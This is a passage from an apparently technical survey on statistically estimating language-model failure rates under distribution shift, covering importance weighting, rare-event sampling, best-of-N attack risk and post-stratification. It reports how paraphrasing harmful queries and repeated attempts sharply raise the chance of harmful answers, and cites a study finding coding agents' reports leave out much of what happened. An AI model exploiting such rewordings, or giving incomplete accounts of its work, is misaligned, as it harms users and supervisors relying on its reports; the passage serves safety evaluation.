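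When the classifier's probability is close to 1, a small error in it can change the odds, and therefore the weight, a lot. If the classifier gave attack-like requests a probability of 97%, their weight would be about 32 and the self-normalised estimate would be 26.6%. Raising that probability by two points, to 99%, would raise the weight to 99 and the estimate by 11 points, to 37.8%.

The aerofoil data had five numerical features, and weights estimated with a classifier worked about as well as the true weights. Text gives a classifier many more features to use. Red-team prompts may differ from ordinary requests in length, vocabulary, punctuation and template, and a flexible classifier can use these differences to separate the two almost perfectly.

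A classifier that separates source cases from target cases almost perfectly ruins the weights. The calibration cases all come from the source, so nearly all of them get a weight close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few that the classifier mistakes for target cases. Suppose it gives 999 of the 1,000 calibration cases a 0.1% probability of being target cases and gives the remaining one 99.9%. The weights still average 1, as they should, but the effective sample size is barely above 1. The estimated failure rate is then close to either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model failed on that one case.

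Near-perfect separation may mean that overlap has failed, in which case no weights will help. It may also come from features unrelated to failure, such as a red team's habit of leaving off the final full stop, which the analyst can safely drop. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, reduced images to a model's predicted class probabilities before estimating weights. If those probabilities were exactly right, the rest of the image would add no information about its label, and the reduction would be harmless. Real predictions are only approximate, so the reduction could lose relevant information. In general, coarser features make overlap easier to satisfy, but they also make it less plausible that cases with the same features have the same chance of failure in both sets.

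### What clipping buys and costs

When weights grow too large, the usual remedy is to clip them, replacing any above a cap with the cap itself. Tibshirani and colleagues had to do this even with five features. In about 2% of cases, one of their classifiers, a random forest, gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. They restricted the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which capped the odds at 99.

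In the running example, capping the weights at 20 raises the effective sample size from 27 to 72, but lowers the self-normalised estimate from 33.1% to 21.8% and the plain estimate to 13.1%. Capping can never raise the plain estimate, because losses aren't negative. The largest weights belong to the cases most over-represented in the target, so if reviewers picked those cases because they looked dangerous, capping understates the risk the reviewers were asking about.

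Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in survey data in *Universal adaptability*. They estimated voting rates for artificial targets that differed more and more from the source. Weighting was nearly unbiased even for extreme shifts, but its estimates varied a lot. Trimming the weights made the estimates much steadier but led to larger errors when the shift was extreme. An analyst who clips can at least publish the estimate at several caps. If it keeps rising with the cap, the clipped estimates probably understate the risk.

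### From an estimate to a high-confidence bound

Learn then Test certifies a setting by rejecting the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. Almeida and colleagues extend it to covariate shift by multiplying each calibration loss L by its importance weight w. Because E_P[wL] = E_Q[L], any valid p-value for the weighted source risk is also valid for the target risk.

Weighted losses range from 0 to the largest weight, B, instead of being only 0 or 1, so the exact binomial test doesn't apply. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that uses only the range, would add 60 × √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 232 percentage points, to the estimate in the running example.

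Almeida and colleagues use a p-value that adapts to how much the losses vary. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each calibration case, stakes part of it on the loss being below α. The stake can depend on earlier cases but not on the current one. If the true risk exceeds α, the bets are unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the analyst can therefore reject the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α once the capital reaches 20. The analyst divides the weighted losses and α by B beforehand, so that the losses lie between 0 and 1.

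The main alternative is rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration case with probability w(x)/B. If the weights are correct, the remaining cases are a sample from the target, so the binomial test applies again. But on average only n/B cases remain, about 17 of the 1,000 in the running example.

Almeida and colleagues compared the two methods on a synthetic bank-fraud dataset. They split it into domains of low, medium and high customer credit risk, without using the fraud labels, so that the domains differed only by covariate shift. Each domain was the target in turn, with the other two as the source. They aimed to keep the false positive rate, the share of legitimate transactions that the system flags, at or below 5% with 95% confidence.

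Ignoring the shift was needlessly cautious in the low and medium domains, but in the high domain it let the false positive rate reach about twice the limit. Both corrections met the limit almost everywhere. The exception was an excess of about 0.25 points in the medium domain, which the paper attributes to errors in the estimated weights. Weighting the losses missed less fraud than rejection sampling in all three domains.

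A false positive rate needs an extra step because it averages only over legitimate transactions, and the mix of legitimate and fraudulent ones can differ between source and target. Almeida and colleagues assign every fraudulent transaction a loss of α before weighting. The average loss over all transactions then exceeds α only if the average over legitimate ones does. An operator could use the same method to bound a monitor's rate of false alarms on harmless replies.

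Their other experiment was a harder test of the method. The source contained six kinds of image, including photographs, paintings and sketches, and each kind was used in turn as the target. Prediction sets were meant to miss the true label at most 10% of the time. The weighted method achieved this only for photographs and quick drawings. For the other four kinds, it brought the miss rate closer to 10% but not down to it. They take this as a sign that the relationship between features and labels had changed. The weighted method produced smaller sets than rejection sampling, but a less cautious method can also exceed the limit by more when its assumptions are wrong.

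Both methods treat the estimated weights as exact and need B in advance. The experiments used the largest estimated weight as B. The weighted method became steadily more cautious as B was raised to as much as three times that value. A p-value based on the normal distribution doesn't require B, but it is only approximately valid, and only in large samples.

The fraud experiments used thousands of calibration cases, but with only a few cases the ranking of the methods can reverse. If 6 of the 17 requests kept in the running example fail, the exact 95% upper bound is 58%. Betting on all 1,000 weighted losses gives a bound of about 79%, even with the best fixed stake chosen in hindsight, because each attack-like failure takes more than half of the gambler's capital.

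### A test on red-team prompts

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) tested a shift from general chat to red-team data. The source was 40,000 scored examples from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset, and the target was 38,961 unscored prompts that people wrote to draw harmful replies from a language model. Flan-T5-XXL, an early open model, generated the replies, and a separate classifier scored their toxicity from 0 to 1.

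They trained a small neural network to tell the two datasets apart using text embeddings, which represent each prompt as a list of numbers. They grouped prompts with similar estimated weights into five bins, computed a confidence interval for the weight in each bin, and applied rejection sampling using the midpoints. Finally, they loosened the bound to allow for uncertainty in the weights, so that it would hold with 90% probability.

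| Median toxicity on red-team prompts | Value |
|---|---|
| Upper bound from the source data, ignoring the shift | 0.00078 |
| Upper bound after correcting for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out red-team prompts | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound narrowly failed. The corrected bound held but was more than 18 times the measured value. This is evidence that the method can work on text, but the test was an easy version of the problem because the source dataset already included requests such as how to sabotage a roller coaster. It therefore overlapped with the target far more than a log of recipes and spreadsheet formulas would.

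A median also gives no information about the worst half of the replies. Bounding the tail this way would be much harder because the method has to allow for uncertain weights. If ε is the width of the widest weight interval, the method subtracts ε/(1−ε) from the share of replies it can certify as below any given toxicity. To bound a median, ε has to be below one third. To bound the 92.5th percentile, as Zollo and colleagues did in their experiment without a shift, it would have to be below about 0.07.

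### One predictor for many targets

Weighting requires new weights for each target. An analyst can instead train a predictor f(x) of the failure probability on the source and average its predictions over unlabelled target inputs. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the predictor's errors cancel out on the target.

A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches by adding the weighted average error on the source, E_P[w(L − f)], to the average prediction. For the monitor that gives every request in the running example a 2.3% chance of failure, the correction is 30.8 points and the total is again 33.1%. Only the predictor or the weights have to be right, because the correction averages zero under any weights when the predictor is right and removes the predictor's error when the weights are right.

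Kim and colleagues sought a predictor that needs no correction. They call a predictor universally adaptable if, for any target, its average prediction is nearly as accurate as an estimate using the best weights in a chosen class. Multicalibration achieves this even if the class contains only an approximation w′ to the true weights w. If |E_P[w′(Y − f)]| ≤ ε, where Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

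|E_Q[Y − f]| = |E_P[w(Y − f)]| ≤ ε + E_P|w − w′|,

because Y − f is never larger than 1 in absolute value. The last term measures how far the true weights are from the nearest ones in the class. To build such a predictor, an algorithm repeatedly looks for a function in the class under which the weighted errors don't average out, and adjusts the predictions until it finds none.

Kim and colleagues used one US health survey to estimate 15-year mortality in another. Mortality was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target, so using the source rate unchanged gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. The error was 2.4 points with weighting, 1.1 with an ordinary random forest and 0.5 with a multicalibrated one. The multicalibrated forest was also more accurate than the ordinary one for most demographic groups, but for people aged 75 and over its error was 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 for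 the ordinary forest.

In the voting experiment, a predictor multicalibrated with linear functions stayed accurate under the artificial shifts. A predictor multicalibrated with decision trees did well when a tree generated the shift, but made considerable errors when a logistic model generated it.

Besides a suitable class of weights, the analyst still needs labelled source data, overlap, a chance of failure given the input that is the same in source and target, and unlabelled target inputs when making the estimate. Multicalibration also doesn't create information about rare cases. To check a monitor under the weights 0.111, 3.33 and 60, the company must estimate E_P[w(Y − f)] from its 1,000 calibration requests. Ten of those requests would dominate the estimate, and its standard error would again be about 10 points.

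## Sampling rare hazards on purpose

The ten attack-like requests dominate the weighted estimate in the running example because random sampling found so few of them. Other hazards are even rarer. A model that answers one request in 10,000 dangerously would give 100,000 dangerous answers a day at a billion requests a day. Yet about 90% of random calibration sets of 1,000 would contain no dangerous answers, and no weights can correct a set without failures.

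### What a clean test shows

If n independent cases produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1−p)ⁿ, falls to 5%. For small p, this chance is close to e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives upper bounds of 0.57% for zero failures in 520 prompts and 0.14% for zero in 2,100.

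A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get through 520 random requests without a failure 59% of the time, and through 2,100 requests 12% of the time. Reducing the chance of a flawless result to below 5% takes about 3,000 requests, more than the largest test suite reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* contains.

Estimating a small rate takes far more data than bounding it. For a true failure rate p and n samples, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is √((1−p)/(np)). When p is small, precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed, and a standard error of 10% of p requires about 100 failures however rare they are. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million samples. For a rate of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement at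 about 100 billion.

### Drawing from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling gets around this by selecting failures deliberately, with known selection probabilities. Testers draw outputs from a proposal, a model that fails more often than the one they are testing. To correct for this, they weight each output y by Q(y)/P(y), where the source P is the proposal and the target Q is the tested model.

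Testers can calculate these weights exactly, without a classifier, if they can read the probability that each model assigns to every token (a word or part of a word) in an output. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of the whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

In the ideal case, 900 draws can replace the million. Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 tries, and the proposal does so 10% of the time. Suppose also that every harmful answer is exactly 1,000 times as likely under the proposal, so its weight is 0.001. About 90 of 900 draws will be harmful, and the estimate is 90 × 0.001 / 900, or 1 in 10,000. Harmless draws add nothing to the sum and harmful draws all have the same weight, so only the number of harmful draws is uncertain. Its standard error is 9, or 10% of 90.

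This works so well because the harmful answers all have the same weight. Yang and colleagues separate the effect of uneven weights from the effect of rarity. With r for the proposal's harmful rate, the squared relative standard error is

(1/n) × [(1−r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how far the mix of harmful answers under the proposal differs from the mix under the tested model. In the ideal case r is 0.1 and χ² is zero, so the bracket is 9. If χ² were 9 instead, the bracket would be 99 and the testers would need 9,900 draws.

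The best possible proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the tested model produces them. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single draw would be enough to find it. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because specifying it requires already knowing the rate.

### How one draw can ruin an estimate

Suppose the harmful answers come in two kinds, A and B, and the tested model gives each kind once in 20,000 draws. The proposal gives kind A in 10% of draws but kind B only once in ten million. Each A answer then has a weight of 0.0005, and each B answer has a weight of 500.

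With 900 draws, testers will almost never see kind B, so their estimate will usually be close to 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. A B will turn up in about one of every 11,000 repetitions, adding 500/900 to the estimate and raising it to 56%. The estimates average out to the true rate over all repetitions, but that doesn't help someone who runs the test once.

The effective sample size does not reveal this problem. In a typical run, the roughly 90 harmful draws all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is also about 90. Yang and colleagues point out that this number can look adequate even when undrawn harmful outputs make the true variance arbitrarily large.

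A standard safeguard is to take a share c of the draws from the tested model itself. The mixed proposal gives output y the probability (1−c)P(y) + cQ(y). This is at least cQ(y), so no weight can exceed 1/c. With c at 10%, the weight of kind B falls from 500 to just under 10. One B among 900 draws then raises the estimate to about 1.1% instead of 56%, though 1.1% is still more than 100 times the true rate. In the ideal case, the safeguard raises the number of draws needed from 900 to only about 1,010.

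Mixing limits the damage from a bad proposal but doesn't improve the proposal, so kind B is still hard to find. B now turns up about once in 200,000 draws, whereas plain sampling from the tested model would find it once in 20,000.

The cap also depends on how testers mix the two models. If they choose one model for each complete output, the output's weight cannot exceed 1/c. If they mix the models' probabilities at every token, 1/c limits only the ratio at each token. The output's weight is the product of these ratios, so at c = 10%, ten tokens could in principle produce a weight of ten billion.

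### A trial on five models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. They added no jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each of five open models, they first generated one greedy answer per query, always choosing the most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers per query at random, and another model judged which were harmful.

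| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries even if the model never gave a harmful one. The result for Olmo-3-7B makes this less worrying, because if the judge raised false alarms equally often on every model, they could account for at most about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 points.

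The proposal for importance sampling was an altered version of each tested model that gave harmful answers more readily. Angell and colleagues chose its settings on 10% of the queries and used the same proposal for all 313. A stronger alteration produced more harmful answers but made the altered model less like the original, so the importance weights became more uneven. In a comparison with 500 draws per query, the chosen settings gave the smallest error for every model.

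The estimates generally agreed with the 10,000-sample reference but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also did at least as well as plain sampling on two other behaviours, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two. That test covered only two models and 20 queries per behaviour.

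The reference estimate is imprecise for rare failures. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. One harmful answer gives an interval from about 0.0003% to 0.056%, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower end. Angell and colleagues also excluded queries with no harmful answers in the reference sample from the comparison, which is selection on the outcome. A query with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 is included only if its reference sample happens to contain a harmful answer, and the reference estimate is then at least ten times too high.

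So the agreement is good evidence for risks of around 1 in 1,000 and above, and weaker evidence near 1 in 10,000. It provides no evidence about the smallest estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion that the method gave for Phi-4 on one query.

Yang and colleagues tested a different proposal method at much lower rates, using events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately in another way, such as a particular token appearing in the output. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, a small older model, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within about a factor of 16 of the truth, on average across events. That would help distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. But a harmful answer can take far more forms than a single token, and a proposal may miss some of them.

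### When the proposal misses part of the hazard

An independent rerun of Angell and colleagues' method went less well. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate. The average of five estimates was 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods.

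Plain sampling should have done better on the first two. The reference rate for disinformation was 2.6%, and at that rate the average of five plain samples of 1,024 has a relative standard error of about 9%. Only 2.3% of the rerun's samples for disinformation were harmful, so the proposal was no more prone to failure than the model it was meant to help measure. Liu and colleagues were testing their own method against it and may not have found the best settings for it. Still, a poor proposal can give a worse estimate than plain sampling.

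Their alternative, called weighted ensemble sampling, draws only from the tested model:

1. Start many outputs at once, each carrying an equal share of the total weight.
2. Pause at fixed points and group the partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in the hazard.
3. Copy outputs in promising groups that contain few of them, drop some from crowded groups, and share each group's total weight among the outputs that remain.
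4. At the end, add up the weights of the harmful outputs.

The estimate is unbiased even when the groups are chosen badly, but bad groups make it noisy. In one test with random groups, 91% of runs found no harmful output. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version had errors of 14% to 26%. Plain sampling would do about as well when failures are this common, so this experiment doesn't show much of an advantage in such cases.

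The method's advantage was clearer when the definition of the hazard changed. Liu and colleagues used a small story-writing model and counted a story as toxic if its score passed a threshold. With the original threshold, the rerun of Angell and colleagues' method was off by 3%. When they lowered the threshold until toxic stories were about 6.6 times as common and reused the same draws, the estimate was 58% too low, because the proposal had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The weighted ensemble versions that grouped partial stories by the model's internal state were off by 1% to 2%.

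A developer who broadens its definition of harm should therefore draw new samples from a new proposal.

### Risk over outputs and risk over queries

So far the query has been fixed and only the output has varied. The overall risk in use also averages over queries. It is Σ D(x) r(x), where D(x) is the probability that a user sends query x and r(x) is again the chance of failure on it. Importance sampling with a known proposal reduces the number of samples needed to estimate r(x), but D(x) remains unknown because no one has a formula for the probability that a user will type a particular sentence.

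Researchers can define a distribution of queries and calculate its weights exactly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton with introducing importance sampling over inputs in this way. The resulting estimate applies only to the artificial distribution. For real users, testers still have to estimate the weights from samples of queries, which is difficult.

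The running example mixes the two levels because its table records only one reply per request. Five of the ten attack-like requests failed, which could mean that those five always fail and the other five never do, or that each of the ten fails half the time. In the first case, measuring every request's risk exactly would still leave a standard error of about 16 percentage points on the group's failure rate, because there are only ten requests. In the second case, exact measurement would remove the uncertainty.

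Small changes in wording show how much the second level can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 queries, without attempting a jailbreak. The estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A user who picked one of the 26 wordings at random would get a harmful answer about 0.7% of the time, even if the other 24 rewordings never produced one.

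Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect of rewording, but fresh samples confirmed that the effect was real. For a subset of 100 queries, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 new answers to the original and to the worst rewording of each. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer was 11% for the original wording and 61% for the worst rewording. So a precise risk estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of the underlying question.

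### Trying the same query many times

Someone who wants a harmful answer can also try again. How much this helps depends on how risk is spread across requests. If half the attack-like requests always get a harmful answer and half never do, ten tries succeed on 50% of them. If every request gets a harmful answer half the time, ten tries succeed on nearly all of them, like the tester's ten rewordings in the earlier example. Sampling only one reply per request doesn't distinguish these cases.

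In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate this spread from a limited number of attempts. They assume that each query has its own fixed probability of a harmful answer per attempt and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of queries that have produced no harmful answer after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where a is one of the distribution's two parameters. If the share is 20% after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, it will be 20% × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 8%, after 1,000 attempts.

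Their simpler baseline treats each query's observed success rate as its true rate, so a query with no successes in 100 attempts counts as one that will never succeed. But by the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 3% per attempt, and at that rate at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The baseline therefore tends to underestimate risk.

Feng and colleagues tested both on 159 harmful queries, with 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. From 100 attempts per query, they predicted the share of queries that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points for the fitted distribution and 12.04 for the baseline. The ranking of attack methods could also change with the number of attempts. One method was less successful than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

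Fitting the distribution on fewer queries made the predictions only slightly worse. The mean error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 queries to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. But Feng and colleagues stress that the fitted parameters describe the chosen queries and attack, and may change if either does. The Beta distribution also implies that every query would eventually succeed given enough attempts. If some queries are truly safe, predictions far beyond the tested range will be too high.

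### Queries nobody has tried

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then receive a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how bad the worst of the new queries will be. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. The theory's central result is that, under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. The paper assumes one of these, the Gumbel shape.

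The method works as follows:

1. For each evaluation query, estimate the probability p of the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries at or above it.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a larger deployment.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have a p of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least 0.1%. Each tenfold step into the tail then multiplies −ln p by 0.75. Extending the line gives a predicted p of about 0.56% for the riskiest query in 10,000, and 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000.

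Jones and colleagues tried this on model-written queries for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This is a real improvement, because underestimates are the more dangerous errors here. However, the line is fitted to only ten points, so a different evaluation set could give a noticeably different one.

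Most of these experiments measured p as the probability of one specific harmful text, because sampling many answers to every query would have taken too much compute. Angell and colleagues' estimates could replace this stand-in. Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast with their own reworded queries. If F(t) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above t is 1−F(t)ⁿ. If 1% of evaluation queries have a risk above t, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too.

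They found that this formula reliably predicted the risk among unseen queries. But they used the observed shares without extending the tail, so the forecast gives no chance of a query riskier than the worst one tested. They also split 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% in the evaluation set and 70% in the deployment set. Because each original query had 25 rewordings, almost every "unseen" query had another version of the same question in the evaluation set. The test shows that the formula works for new wordings of familiar questions, which is easier than predicting the risk of new questions.

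Both forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption about prompts, although it bounds the average of the worst losses instead of forecasting the largest risk. Jones and colleagues state the assumption and suggest drawing evaluation queries from past use or a small trial release. They did not test what happens when the distribution changes or when users adapt their queries to the model.

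A forecast of the worst case depends heavily on this assumption because only a few queries determine the forecast. If the company in the running example evaluated 100 random requests from its log, there would be a 37% chance that none was attack-like. In that case, the ten highest scores would come from sensitive and ordinary requests, and the line would extrapolate from the tail of those requests' scores. If the evaluation queries came from the outside reviewers instead, about 60 of the 100 would be attack-like, and the forecast would apply to a million queries chosen the way the reviewers choose them.

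## Post-stratification

Estimating an importance weight for every request is hard when the requests are text, but a company may know roughly what kinds of requests the target contains, and post-stratification needs little more than that. An analyst sorts the labelled cases into groups (strata, in survey statistics), estimates the failure rate in each, and averages the rates, weighting each by its group's share of the target. The "post" refers to sorting the cases after sampling them. The 33.1% calculated earlier for the reviewers' requests was a post-stratified estimate.

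### The estimator and its variance

Let Q_k be group k's share of the target, n_k the number of calibration cases in the group, p_k its true failure rate and p̂_k the rate observed in the calibration set. The estimate is Σ Q_k p̂_k, and its variance is

Σ Q_k² p_k(1−p_k)/n_k.

Each observed rate has the usual binomial variance, p_k(1−p_k)/n_k. Multiplying a rate by Q_k multiplies its variance by Q_k², and the variances add up because the groups contain different cases. In practice the analyst replaces p_k with p̂_k. For the running example this gives:

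| Group | Target share | Failure rate | Cases | Part of estimate (points) | Part of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 1% | 900 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 |
| Sensitive | 30% | 10% | 90 | 3.0 | 0.00009 |
| Attack-like | 60% | 50% | 10 | 30.0 | 0.00900 |
| All | 100% | | 1,000 | 33.1 | 0.00909 |

The variance is 0.00909, which gives a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. The ten attack-like requests account for 99% of the variance. Ten more of them would cut the standard error to 6.8 points, while thousands more ordinary requests would barely reduce it.

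### The same answer as weighting by group

Suppose we give every case in group k the weight Q_k/(n_k/n), which is the group's share of the target divided by its share of the n calibration cases. The weights then add up to n, and the weighted failures in group k add up to n·Q_k·p̂_k. Summing the weighted failures over all groups and dividing by the total weight gives the post-stratified estimate, Σ_k Q_k p̂_k. Post-stratification is therefore self-normalised importance weighting in which every case in a group has the same weight and the observed mix of the calibration set is used in place of the source distribution.

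Using the observed mix helps when the calibration set is unusual. The earlier draw with 14 attack-like requests pushed the self-normalised estimate up to 36.4%, but post-stratification still gives 33.1%, because the extra requests make the estimate of that group's failure rate more precise without increasing the group's share. The self-normalised estimate's standard error of about 10 points included this chance variation in the mix, whereas the post-stratified estimate's 9.5 points is calculated with the group sizes taken as given.

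Post-stratification requires only the group shares, not a classifier's odds for each input. The analyst gets the shares by counting how many of the reviewers' requests fall into each group.

### Which requests to label

If the company can sort its log into groups before anyone checks the replies, it can choose how many requests to label from each group. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when n_k is proportional to Q_k√(p_k(1−p_k)). In the running example, labeling 400 requests (10 ordinary, 90 sensitive and 300 attack-like) would bring the standard error down to 2 points, which would take more than 20,000 labels with random sampling.

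The company would still have to sort about 30,000 logged requests to find 300 attack-like ones, but software can do this. It would also need rough estimates of the failure rates beforehand, which a small pilot can provide. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) suggest this kind of oversampling, followed by a correction, for failures too rare to appear in a million randomly chosen conversations.

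### Two recent uses in AI evaluation

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, used post-stratification to correct a test set that their own quality check had distorted. To test whether a user's writing style affects a model's answers, they had a language model rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people. The model sometimes refused, and the quality check removed rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. If hard questions dropped out more often than easy ones, the remaining set would be too easy.

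To correct for this, they sorted the original questions into ten groups by the ten tested models' average score. They then scored each model on the surviving rewrites in each group and weighted the groups by their shares of the original benchmark. Writing style affected accuracy. On commonsense questions, for example, the open model Qwen-3-32b scored 78% for the best-scoring quarter of personas and 73% for the worst.

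This case is favourable for post-stratification because the target is a finite list of questions, so its group shares are known exactly. However, the correction here covers only difficulty. If one persona's rewrites survive mainly for questions about simple events, and those questions suit its style, the comparison will still be biased in that persona's favour.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a supervisor can learn from a coding agent's reports. They generated 4,799 usable questions about what had happened during 37 programming tasks. A language model scored 92.7% on these questions with the agent's full record and 52.0% with only the reports.

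Their sampling had favoured facts rated more important, which made up 56.7% of the eligible facts but were the subject of 63.4% of the questions. As a check, they sorted the questions into 20 strata, by ten categories of fact and two levels of importance, and reweighted them to match the eligible facts, with weights from 0.88 to 2.38. The gap grew by 0.88 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.5 points. A second version of the gap, in which the agent itself answered the questions, grew by 0.85 points.

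Reweighting changes an average by Σ (Q_k − S_k)p_k, where S_k is group k's share of the sample. The change is small if the sample shares were already nearly right or if the groups have similar rates. Neither is true in the running example. A small change like the one Xu and colleagues found is reassuring about the importance ratings, but it is no evidence about features they didn't use for grouping.

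### What has to hold within a group

Post-stratification corrects only the mix of groups. It assumes that within each group, cases in the target fail as often as cases in the calibration set. *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data* (2025) bases its post-stratified estimates on a stronger assumption common in survey work, a response homogeneity group model, under which everyone in a group is equally likely to respond. Chances of responding can differ within a group without causing bias if the differences are unrelated to the answer.

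If group k's failure rate is b_k higher among the target cases than among the calibration cases, the estimate is too low by Σ Q_k b_k. Suppose the reviewers tend to pick the cleverer attacks, which succeed 60% of the time instead of 50%. The true failure rate on their requests is then 39.1%, and the estimate is six points too low.

An analyst with two separately collected samples can sometimes see this assumption fail. The 37 tasks in Xu and colleagues' main sample came from a collection of 76 and were easier than the rest. Tasks rated at one to four hours of work made up 10.8% of the sample but 25.0% of the collection. Averaged over tasks, the gap between record and reports was 39.1 points in the main sample and 43.9 in the remaining tasks. If difficulty explained the difference, reweighting both sets to match the whole collection's difficulty mix should have brought the two figures together,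 but they moved slightly further apart, to 39.9 and 45.6.

Something other than recorded difficulty therefore separated the two sets. Chance may account for part of the difference, since each set had fewer than 40 tasks. Xu and colleagues also measured the second set later and entirely with a newer version of their prompts, so they can't attribute the difference to any one cause.

### Coarse groups and fine groups

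As with the features used for importance weights, narrower groups make the assumption more believable but contain fewer cases.

Suppose the company had recorded only whether a request was ordinary. The 100 non-ordinary calibration requests, including 14 failures, would then form a single group representing 90% of the target. The estimate would be 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 14%, or 12.7%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. This looks three times as precise as the three-group estimate, but it is 20 points too low because most of the reviewers' non-ordinary requests are attack-like, while most of the company's are sensitive. The standard error doesn't include this bias, so choosing the grouping with the smallest standard error would favour the worse estimate.

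If the company splits the attack-like requests into five equally common types, a random sample of ten attack-like requests has a 48% chance of missing at least one type, which leaves the analyst with no rate for that type to put into the sum. Types with a single sampled request are almost as bad. Their observed failure rate has to be 0% or 100%, so p̂_k(1−p̂_k) is zero and the variance formula assigns no uncertainty to the rates that are least certain.

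Xu and colleagues ran into this problem in a side study of 200 questions, in which two language models judged whether each question mattered to a supervisor's decisions. According to one model's labels, the gap between record and reports was 36.4 points for relevant questions and 49.6 for irrelevant ones. Post-stratification by category and importance reversed the order, with gaps of 48.0 and 44.9 points respectively. The 95% interval for relevant questions also grew from about 20 points wide to about 40. Several groups with only one question or very few carried large weights. Xu and colleagues rightly decline to treat the reversal as a finding.

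### Raking

Fine groups create a second difficulty, which is that the analyst needs the target's share of every combination of features. A company might know that half the target requests are attack-like and half are not in English, without knowing how many are both. Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, uses only the separate totals:

1. Scale the weights of attack-like and other requests so that their shares match the target.
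2. Scale the weights of English and non-English requests so that theirs match. This usually disturbs the shares from the first step.
3. Repeat both steps until the weights match both sets of shares.

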